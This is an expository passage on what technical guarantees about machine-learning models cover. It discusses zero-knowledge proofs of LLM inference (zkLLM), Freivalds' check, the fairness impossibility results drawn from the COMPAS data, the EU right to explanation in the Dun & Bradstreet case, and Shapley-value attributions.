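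Encryption need not make a model less accurate. *Cerium* (2025) reports the same accuracy with and without encryption, 91.4 per cent for an image network on CIFAR-10 and 69.3 per cent for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The language model is therefore wrong about 31 per cent of the time either way.

Fan and colleagues assume that the server may try to learn the client's data but follows the instructions. If it ran a smaller model instead, the prompt would stay private, but the client would decrypt the smaller model's answer without noticing. The client needs a separate proof that the server did the right calculation.

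### Freivalds' check

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and checking a product is much faster than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple way to do this in 1977. Suppose somebody claims that C = AB, where all three matrices have n rows and n columns:

1. After the other party has committed to C, draw a random list r of n numbers.
2. Compute Br, and multiply the result by A.
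3. Compute Cr, and accept if the two results are equal.

Each of the three products takes n² multiplications, while computing AB in the usual way takes n³. For n = 4,096, the check takes 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

Let D be AB − C. If the claim is false, D has at least one nonzero entry, say in column j. In the same row, Dr equals that entry times rⱼ, plus terms that do not involve rⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one value of rⱼ makes the total zero. If each number in r is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a false claim therefore passes with probability at most ½, and it passes twenty independent checks with probability below one in a million. If the numbers are instead drawn uniformly from the integers modulo a prime p, with all arithmetic done modulo p, a single check reduces the probability to at most 1/p.

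For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed product has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), both sides give (19, 43) and the check misses the mistake. With r = (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), so the check fails. It detects this mistake whenever the second number in r is 1, which is half the time.

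### How zkLLM proves an answer

Freivalds' check requires all three matrices, but a company will not show its weights to a verifier such as a regulator or a customer. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a four-part zero-knowledge proof for this case.

First, the company publishes a commitment to the weights, a much shorter piece of data that hides the weights but prevents the company from changing them later. A commitment to one weight w has the form gʷ·hʳ, where g and h are public elements of a suitable mathematical group and r is a random number that hides w.

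Second, it translates the model into arithmetic on whole numbers. It multiplies every value by 2¹⁶, rounds the result, and does all later calculations modulo a prime p of about 2²⁵⁴. This changes the model very little. The perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of LLaMA2 with 13 billion parameters rises from 6.520 to 6.528.

Third, it proves the matrix products with the sumcheck protocol, which is related to Freivalds' check. The verifier's random numbers combine all the entries of C into one number, which must equal a sum of n products formed from A and B. In each round, the company sends a quadratic polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are the totals of the two halves of the sum. The verifier checks that these add up to the claimed total, then picks a random point, and the polynomial's value there becomes the claimed total for the next round. Two different quadratics agree at at most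 two points, so a false total goes undetected in a round with probability at most 2/p. For n = 4,096, there are 12 rounds. The last one leaves a claim about one number derived from A and one derived from B, and the company proves that both match its commitments.

Last, it proves the non-linear steps by lookup. Both sides have a table of every permitted input with its output, and the company shows that all its secret pairs are in the table. Suppose, for simplicity, that the secret values are 2, 2 and 5 and the table contains the numbers 1 to 5. Then

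1/(X+2) + 1/(X+2) + 1/(X+5) = 2/(X+2) + 1/(X+5),

where the right-hand side uses only table entries and how often each occurs. If one of the secret values were 7, the left-hand side would contain 1/(X+7), and no combination of table entries could match it. The verifier tests the equation at one random X. The exponentials in the attention mechanism have too many possible inputs for one table, so zkLLM splits each input into parts and multiplies the results, just as e⁻³·²⁵ is e⁻³ times e⁻⁰·²⁵.

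The table shows what this required for a 2,048-token text on one A100 graphics processor. OPT is an older family of open models.

| Model | Committing to the weights | Proving | Proof size | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 12 s | 74 s | 141 kB | 0.3 s |
| OPT, 13 billion | 1,270 s | 713 s | 160 kB | 3.7 s |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 531 s | 620 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 986 s | 803 s | 188 kB | 4.0 s |

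The company commits to the weights only once. Using a hundred times as many parameters increased the proving time less than tenfold and hardly increased the size of the proof.

### Proofs of inference since 2024

The main commercial motive for such proofs is that a provider can save money by secretly running a smaller model, as Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT*. According to *NanoZK* (2026), only contracts deter providers from doing this today.

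Full proofs are still too slow for ordinary use. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for the smallest GPT-2 on a text of only 16 tokens took 104 seconds with 32 processor threads. On graphics processors, the most efficient system known to Song (*FlashProve-Next*, 2026) takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as the model takes to read the prompt.

Full proofs also cover a whole-number copy of the model, whereas the provider's server uses rounded decimals. Small differences add up over a long text, and the copy may pick a different next word. Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking a random sample of the steps the server actually carried out. By default, this only rules out cases where half or more of the computation was bad. A provider who cheats on half of it passes 105 random checks with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even with 2⁶⁴ attempts the chance of succeeding is about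 one in two trillion. But the guarantee does not cover a provider who cheats on 49 per cent. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 691 checks.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further and gives up the strict guarantee. The server reveals its recorded values along a path through the network, and the verifier assumes that a different model's values would differ noticeably. Committing to the record takes 6 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the same computation. Another alternative is trusted hardware, a chip that certifies what it has run. Goldwasser calls it the big player these days, but customers have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers keep finding ways to extract secrets from such chips.

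### Proofs of training

A proof of training, which ties a model to a stated dataset and training program, has to cover every update to the weights. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* gives a proving time of about one minute per update for a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per update for another system, used on a somewhat old image network. At 15 minutes per update, a run of 100,000 updates, as many as VaultGemma had, would take almost three years to prove.

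Liang and colleagues therefore prove how well the finished model performs, without proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds, and verifying the proof takes less than half a second.

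This could give outsiders an error bound for a secret model. If the auditor draws 2,000 tasks at random from the conditions of use and scores each answer as right or wrong, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model's risk is at most 2.7 percentage points above the proven error rate. At 131 seconds per task, the proofs would take about three days. Cryptography ensures that the score is genuine and belongs to the committed model, but it does not keep the bound valid under distribution shift.

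### What the security proof rests on

Goldwasser describes a standard recipe in cryptography. Researchers define the task, the adversary's powers and what counts as secure. Then they build a system and give a proof, called a reduction, that breaking it would require solving a problem everyone believes is hard.

The commitment in zkLLM gives a short example. Suppose a company could open the same commitment to two different weights, w and w′, using random numbers r and r′. Then gʷ·hʳ = gʷ′·hʳ′, and therefore

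h = gˣ, where x = (w − w′)/(r′ − r).

The company would have found the discrete logarithm of h, the power to which one must raise g to get h. Nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer for the groups that cryptographers use, so breaking the commitment on such a computer would require a major mathematical discovery.

The verifier does not have to trust the company, its data or its software. She draws the random numbers herself after the company has committed to its claim, so the small probability of error comes from her own draws rather than from a sample of data, as it does in an error bound.

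Cryptographic guarantees are conditional too, because nobody has proven that computing discrete logarithms or solving learning with errors is hard. Szyller nevertheless classes them as guarantees that provably hold. A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms quickly, so new proofs of zkLLM's type could be forged. Proofs checked before such a computer existed would remain trustworthy, because a cheater would have needed one to forge them. But anyone who had stored an encrypted prompt could decrypt it once its encryption scheme was broken.

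### Correctly computed wrong answers

Cryptographic proofs can rule out dishonest computation, but not errors that come from the model itself. zkLLM can prove in 13 minutes that an answer came from LLaMA2, even if the answer gives the wrong date for a poet's birth. CryptoNets keeps its predictions encrypted, but at 99 per cent accuracy about 590 of them an hour are wrong. Song explicitly excludes the truth of information that a model gets from outside tools. Cryptography also limits testing, because under standard assumptions a dishonest developer can use it to hide flaws in a network that no efficient test of its answers will reveal.

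Two lines of research use interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a more powerful prover, to establish something about the quality of the answers.

In 2021, Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff asked how a client can check that a model is nearly the best in its class without training one herself. An ordinary test can show that a model is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but not whether another model in the class would do much better.

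Suppose a program calls an apple ripe if a colour reading is at least 50. The developer tells the fruit packer that 10 per cent of all apples are ripe but read below 50, and another 10 per cent are unripe but read 50 or more, so the program is wrong on 20 per cent of apples. A higher threshold would still misjudge the first group, and a lower one would still misjudge the second, so no threshold can have an error below 10 per cent. The packer can check the two percentages on a random sample and so learn that the program's error is at most twice the lowest any threshold can achieve.

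For one threshold, this doesn't reduce the number of apples he needs, because he could find a good threshold himself with about as many. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for a more complicated class of models, verifying takes far fewer examples than learning. For another class, which includes small decision trees, the learner has to choose inputs and ask for their labels, while the verifier needs only random labelled examples. They also found a class for which verifying takes almost as many examples as learning. None of these results covers the deep networks in use today, and even a model that is provably near the best in its class may be wrong too often to be useful.

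### Models that prove their answers

The self-proving models of Amit and colleagues provide a guarantee for each answer. A fixed program checks each answer by sending the model queries, and it must reject any wrong answer with high probability. Training is meant to increase the share of inputs for which the model gives a correct answer and passes the check.

Their test case is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. The model also has to supply two coefficients, here 4 and −5, for which

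4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. Since 18 divides both numbers, it is their greatest common divisor. The checker needs only a few multiplications and divisions.

According to the Strachey Lecture, a model trained in the ordinary way gave the right answer 99.8 per cent of the time, but without proofs. After training on examples of proofs, the checker accepted the model's proofs for about 60 per cent of inputs, and better training methods raised this to 96 per cent. For the other 4 per cent, the user gets no confirmed answer but never accepts a wrong one, which is a much stronger guarantee than an average error of 0.2 per cent.

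No one needs a language model to find common divisors, since Euclid's algorithm is faster and always right. The method would be valuable for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding a mathematical proof that a computer can verify line by line. It requires an exact definition of a correct answer, just as formal verification requires an exact definition of the property to be verified. Goldwasser leaves open what correctness should mean for ordinary language. One could check answers against a database of accepted facts, but the guarantee would then be only as good as the database.

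### The terms of a cryptographic guarantee

Homomorphic encryption guarantees that a server learns nothing about the content of an input or the answer, provided that the learning-with-errors problem is hard. The client encrypts her own data, so she doesn't have to trust the server to keep it secret. A proof of inference guarantees that a committed model, usually in a whole-number version, produced a given output from a given input, provided that the commitment is secure and the software has no serious bugs. Neither guarantee requires an assumption about the distribution of inputs. For language models, both methods take minutes where ordinary use takes seconds or less. Anyone with the commitment, the input, the output and the proof can check a proof of inference in seconds, even if the weights remain secret. The proof doesn't show that the answer is true, so that has to be checked separately.

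## The COMPAS risk score: what a fairness guarantee covers

A cryptographic proof can show that a program computed its answers correctly, but not that its mistakes are spread evenly among the people it assesses. The best-known dispute about uneven mistakes concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS is not a neural network, but its records from one Florida county became a standard dataset for testing methods meant to make classifiers fair. The dispute also led to proofs that some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible.

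### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. According to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, the developer, Northpointe, keeps the exact calculation secret. In 2016, ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County through a public records request. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 people with what they did over the next two years. It counts a new offence that led to a jail booking as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

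| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Labelled higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false-positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended (false-negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (predictive value) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

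ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Northpointe's reply addresses a judge who wants to know how likely a person with this label is to reoffend, while ProPublica's concern is that of a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know how likely he is to get the label anyway.

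Each side's complaint corresponds to a formal definition of fairness:

- Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group gets the label.
- Equalised odds requires equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates.
- Calibration requires that among people with the same score, the same share of each group reoffends. For a yes-or-no label, the corresponding requirement is equal predictive value, or predictive parity.

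In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalised odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another, as long as it accepts the same share of each. If the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor, while equalised odds allows one.

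### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's kind of fairness leads to the differences that ProPublica found. Let p be a group's base rate, FNR its false-negative rate and PPV its predictive value. The share of the group who reoffend and have a higher-risk label is p·(1 − FNR). For every PPV correct labels there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the share with a wrong higher-risk label is p·(1 − FNR)·(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

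FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people differ only in their base rate: 500 people reoffend in the first group and 400 in the second. In both groups, the label has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false-negative rate of 0.35. In the first group, 325 of the people who reoffend get the label. Since 60 per cent of labels are right, another 217 people get it wrongly, which is 43 per cent of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second group, 260 of the people who reoffend get the label and another 173 people get it wrongly, which is 29 per cent of the 600 who do not reoffend.

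To lower the first group's false-positive rate to 29 per cent at the same predictive value, the score would have to miss 57 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 35 per cent. Northpointe could not have removed the imbalance by adjusting the formula unless it gave up predictive parity or predicted perfectly.

The imbalance still matters to defendants. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone with a higher-risk label the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. With ProPublica's rates and a 12-month gap between the penalties, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants.

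ProPublica also made a mistake with its data. Of the people it had observed for less than two years, it dropped only those who had not reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that correcting this lowers the overall base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent but has little effect on the error rates. Each error rate is calculated from only reoffenders or only non-reoffenders. Predictive value depends on both groups, so it falls from 61 to about 52 per cent if the overall error rates stay at 32 and 37 per cent.

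A more basic problem is that the records show arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest black people more often for the same behaviour, some people count as reoffenders only because the police caught them, while others who did the same things do not, and no calculation from this table can correct for that.

### The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that state a probability in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They consider three conditions: scores match the actual reoffending rate in each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

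The core of the proof is short. In a group with base rate p, let a be the average score of reoffenders and b that of everyone else. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so

p·a + (1 − p)·b = p, which means (1 − p)·b = p·(1 − a).

If a is less than 1, then b/(1 − a) equals p/(1 − p). Since a and b are the same in both groups, p must also be the same. If a is 1, then b is 0, and the score is always right. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the three conditions nearly hold, either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to human judges as well as programs.

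Unequal error rates are not proof of discrimination. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20 per cent chance on each of ten days in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts matched how often it rained in each city, yet on dry days they averaged 80 per cent in one and 20 per cent in the other. The example leaves out the harm that a bad prediction can do to a defendant, who may lose his freedom, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that past discrimination can justify a deliberate correction.

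### Equal error rates by lottery

Since the definitions conflict, a developer has to choose one before guaranteeing fairness. Hardt and colleagues show how to make any trained classifier satisfy equalised odds. Their method randomly changes some of its predicted labels, with a probability that depends on the group and the label. With two groups and two labels there are four probabilities, and a linear program finds the values that equalise the odds with the fewest errors.

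For ProPublica's table, the solution is to change 15 per cent of black defendants' higher-risk labels to low risk, and 19 per cent of white defendants' low-risk labels to higher risk. Both groups then have false-positive and false-negative rates of about 38 per cent. The overall error rate rises from 34.9 to 38.4 per cent, and the predictive value for white defendants falls from 59 to 51 per cent. About 310 white defendants would get a worse label at random, which courts would be unlikely to accept. The method needs less randomness if it starts from the ten-point score, because it can then use a different threshold for each group. Either way, it requires data on each defendant's race, which the law may not allow it to use.

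Hardt and colleagues say that they ignore sampling error and assume the true rates are known. The error rates are exactly equal for the people in the table, but only approximately so for next year's defendants.

### Multicalibration

Calibration can hide unfairness within a group. A lender could assign everyone in a poor neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average probability of repaying. The score would be calibrated, but people who would certainly repay could not get a loan.

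Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration in every sufficiently large group that a simple rule can pick out, such as any combination of four attributes. They call this multicalibration. Their algorithm looks for a group and a score level at which the actual rate differs from the score by more than a tolerance α, shifts those people's scores, and repeats. Each shift brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so the process must end. Each search depends on the results of earlier ones, so the algorithm adds noise to its measurements, as one can when reusing a test set many times.

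The number of people needed is of the order of

ln(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5),

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 77,520 groups defined by four of them. For a tolerance of 5 percentage points and groups of at least a tenth of the population, the formula gives about 5 billion people, leaving out constants. This is a worst case, and the algorithm probably works with far fewer. Testing a finished predictor is much cheaper. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, about 12,000 fresh cases in the smallest group are enough to check its average score in all these groups to within 5 points.

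Multicalibration should reduce accuracy only slightly, because the corrections move scores toward the truth. The theorem guarantees only that average squared error rises by at most 6α. For α = 0.05 that is 0.3, which is more than the total error from giving everyone a score of 0.5 (at most 0.25).

### Algorithms that can refuse to return a model

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), account for sampling error during training. The user defines a measure of unfairness, sets a limit on it, and chooses δ. The algorithm splits the data in two, uses the first part to find a promising model, and tests that model on the second part with Hoeffding's inequality or Student's t-test. If the test cannot confirm with confidence 1 − δ that the model stays within the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

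They tried this on 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods, including a neural network, predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The new algorithm kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with approximately 95 per cent confidence. The confidence level is approximate because this version uses the t-test, which assumes that averages are close to normally distributed. On a four-point scale, using Hoeffding's inequality instead would have required over 200,000 students of each sex, even if the measured errors were identical. A second experiment tested five definitions of fairness, and two earlier methods for fair classification each violated at least one.

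The δ limits how often the algorithm returns an unfair model, but not what share of the returned models are unfair. If every candidate is unfair, the algorithm may still return a model in up to 5 per cent of runs, and every model it returns will be unfair. As with repeated attempts at certification, a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass.

### Error bounds for small groups

The test on the second part of the data uses an ordinary test-set bound. The bound applies because a group's false-positive rate is the classifier's error rate on members who did not reoffend. If there are 100 such people in a group, the true false-positive rate may be up to 12 points above the measured one, at 95 per cent confidence. When two such groups are compared, both rates are uncertain, so the true rates may differ by up to 30 points even if the measured ones are equal.

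ProPublica had 1,795 black and 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend. If we treat them as a random sample, that is enough to conclude that the true gap was at least 14 points. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points, even an auditor who measures no gap needs about 3,500 non-reoffenders in each group. An auditor may never find that many among young women of a small minority in one county. A fairness guarantee is therefore harder to get than an overall error bound from the same data, and hardest for the smallest groups.

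### When the population changes

Distribution shift can break one fairness guarantee and leave another intact. In the example with a base rate of 50 per cent, suppose the rate falls to 40 per cent while the error rates stay at 43 and 35 per cent. Equalised odds still holds if it held before, but the predictive value drops from 60 to 50 per cent.

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) bounds the worst unfairness over every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the data. This distance measures how far the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the simplest version, each person's features may move by a small fixed distance. In the worst case, everyone near the decision boundary crosses it in the direction that widens the gap between groups. If 5 per cent of black non-reoffenders are just below the boundary and 4 per cent of white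 non-reoffenders are just above it, the worst-case gap is the measured gap plus 9 percentage points.

The method covers neural networks whose scores change smoothly and are not too flat near the boundary, and it has a guarantee for finite samples. But it assumes that labels and recorded group membership are correct, and that each group's base rate, the share who reoffend, stays fixed. It therefore doesn't cover the change that matters most in Chouldechova's identity. In 2022, Stephen Giguere and colleagues, including Thomas, had covered roughly the opposite case, in which the sizes of subgroups change but the people within each stay alike. Both methods require someone to specify in advance how the future may differ from the past.

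*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures what happens when that statement is wrong. It studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough, rather than fairness, but its certificates are of the same statistical kind. One system handled requests to a virtual assistant, and 6.25 per cent of those requests were outside its scope. When that share rose to 30 per cent, only 75.3 per cent of its accepted answers were right. Reweighting the data using the new share raised this to 93.5 per cent, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. The results were worse when the correct answers changed but the requests did not. At the higher of two levels of change, recalibrating on fresh labels made the system refuse every request.

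### Is fairness ahead of safety?

Fairness guarantees are not ahead of error bounds, because they neither hold under weaker assumptions nor need less data. They need the same i.i.d. sample as an error bound, plus correct group labels and enough people in every group. The multicalibration theorem, which needs data on 5 billion people, is about as far from practical use as error bounds based on network size. Differential privacy does hold under weaker assumptions, because the developer supplies its randomness.

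Fairness researchers are ahead in stating what they guarantee. Because of the impossibility theorems, anyone who claims fairness has to say which definition they mean and accept that they may be giving up another. A single error rate doesn't show that choice. An algorithm that returns nothing unless a limit holds is also a good idea, but it works just as well for a limit on the overall error rate. So the COMPAS case does not support the claim that error bounds trail fairness guarantees.

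### The terms of a fairness guarantee

A statistical fairness guarantee limits the difference between groups in a stated average, such as the false-positive rate, for one classifier or for any classifier that a training program returns. It assumes that the data are independent and come from the conditions of use, and that the recorded outcomes and group memberships are correct. Meeting it requires labelled cases from every group, usually sacrifices some accuracy, and often rules out another kind of fairness. Anyone who has the predictions, outcomes and group labels can check it without seeing the model. ProPublica could do this for COMPAS, whose formula was secret, only because Florida's records were open.

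## A refused phone contract: what an explanation guarantees

A fairness guarantee compares groups, so one person can't learn from it why a program decided against her. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit check had rated her a bad risk. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation. Mathematicians have proposed exact definitions of a good explanation, but an explanation can meet all of them even when the decision was wrong.

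### The customer and the credit agency

Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had assessed the customer, whom the court papers call CK. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of its calculation, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. In 2019, an Austrian court ruled this explanation insufficient. The agency added nothing to it, and the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

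According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the next court noticed that the agency had shown CK a very good score, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month. The agency had apparently explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal. The court's expert wanted CK to receive the formula, the data about her, the value the formula gave to each item, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. With that list, she could have checked whether the explanation was true.

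The CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The agency has to show anything it considers a trade secret to the authority or court, which then decides how much CK may see. The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data.

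### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a second right to explanation. People can ask whoever used a high-risk system to explain its role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike CK's right under the GDPR, which covers decisions that a machine makes alone, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope.

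The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, doesn't change the date for Article 86. But it postpones the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so the right to an explanation probably has little practical effect before then. Systems already on the market by that date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private agency that doesn't significantly change the design of an old scoring model may therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

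### Shapley values

Neither law defines how much one piece of data contributed to a result. The best-known definition comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley asked how people who earn money together should divide it when they contribute unequally. For a network, the input features take the place of the people, and the amount to divide is the difference between the output for this customer and the output without any information about her. Each feature's share of that difference is called its attribution.

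Suppose a credit model estimates the probability that a customer will pay her bills from her income and her payment record. The output is 0.3 with neither input, 0.5 with income alone, 0.4 with the payment record alone and 0.9 with both. Together the inputs add 0.6, which is to be divided between them. Income adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. Shapley's method averages each input's contribution over all possible orders, so income gets (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35 and the payment record gets (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25.

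For p features, let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(p − |S| − 1)!/p! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers all sets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the share of all p! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

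- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole difference.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same attribution.
- Null feature: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

The example shows why the axioms allow only one division. The output is 0.3, plus 0.2 if A is present, plus 0.1 if B is present, plus another 0.3 if both are. Additivity lets us divide each part separately. The 0.2 goes to A and the 0.1 to B, because the other feature has no effect on that part. The last 0.3 appears only when both are present, so by symmetry each gets half. This again gives 0.35 for A and 0.25 for B, and the same argument works for any number of features.

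The equal split of that last 0.3 comes from the symmetry axiom, not from any measurement of the model. This convention is reasonable, but it determines part of the 0.35 that a customer is told her income contributed.

### What "absent" means

A network needs a value for every input, so somebody has to decide what it receives when a feature is absent. One option is a fixed value, such as zero or a black pixel. Another is to draw the missing values at random from other customers' data and average the outputs, but this can produce impossible customers, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of mortgage payments. A third is to draw only from customers who match the person being assessed on the features that are present.

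This choice can change how much credit each input gets. Suppose a model uses only monthly income, but the file also lists annual income. The average output is 0.3 and this customer's is 0.9. If we draw the missing values independently of the known ones, annual income never changes the output, so monthly income gets the whole difference of 0.6. If we draw them from customers who match on the known values, either income determines the other, so each gets 0.3 even though the model never uses the annual figure. Both methods satisfy all four axioms, but the first measures how the model uses its inputs, while the second measures what we can infer about its output from the data.

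### The cost of exact values

With p features there are 2^p sets, or about a million for 20 features. The apple packer's 100-pixel pictures would each have about 10³⁰. Fast exact methods exist for some models, such as decision trees. But in 2021 Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, under the common choice of averaging over independent features, exact calculation is intractable even for a model as simple as logistic regression.

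Sampling is much easier. If the output is a probability, adding a feature changes it by at most 1 in either direction, whatever order the features are added in. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 74,000 random orders are enough to estimate one feature's Shapley value to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however many features there are.

### Rate-distortion explanations

Kutyniok's group instead looked for features that are enough to keep the output nearly the same. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) call a set of features relevant if the expected output hardly changes when the other features take random values. Up to a constant factor, the distortion is the average squared change in the output, and the rate is the size of the set. The best explanation is the smallest set whose distortion stays within a chosen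 limit.

In the credit example, suppose missing features take fixed values. Keeping only income changes the output from 0.9 to 0.5, a distortion of 0.16. Keeping only the payment record gives a distortion of 0.25. With a limit of 0.2, income alone is the best explanation, and with a limit of 0.1 the explanation needs both features.

Macdonald and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is complete for a class called NP^PP. Computer scientists believe this class is harder than NP, which includes the search for counterexamples in formal verification. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but checking a proposed set of ten pixels out of 100 black-or-white ones exactly means averaging over the 2⁹⁰ ways to fill in the others. Even approximating the smallest set is NP-hard if theAI must guarantee, in every case, an answer substantially better than naming every pixel, which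 is always valid but useless.

The team therefore gives each pixel a relevance score between 0 and 1 and uses a heuristic to look for good scores. The heuristic did better than established methods on two sets of images, particularly when the explanation had to be short. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) fixes the number of relevant features in advance. A later extension, CartoonX, describes the picture by larger patterns instead of single pixels, and Kutyniok uses it to show what may have misled a network that misclassified an image.

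None of these methods guarantees the smallest set, but a user can check that a given set is sufficient. With 10,000 random fillings and outputs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true distortion to at most 0.012 more than the measured value. A stricter definition requires the answer to stay the same for every possible filling, and a verification tool can sometimes prove this for a small network. In 2024, João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang used that definition to show that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

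### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Kutyniok argues that explanation methods used to meet legal requirements must be reliable, and she prefers Shapley values and information theory because they have a theoretical foundation. A refused customer is most likely to ask what they could change to get a different answer, and that foundation does not cover this question.

Suppose two credit models use only income. Both output 0.5 for a customer who earns 2,000 euros a month, and 0.4 for everyone in the comparison data, who all earn more than 3,000. The attributions must add up to the difference between her output and the average, so her income gets +0.1 in both models. But near 2,000 euros, the first model's output rises by 0.01 for every extra 100 euros, while the second model's output falls by the same amount. She therefore can't tell from the attribution whether a higher salary would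 help.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference from the average. It is linear if it treats each function on its own when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature. SHAP, the most popular version of Shapley values, satisfies both conditions. So does integrated gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

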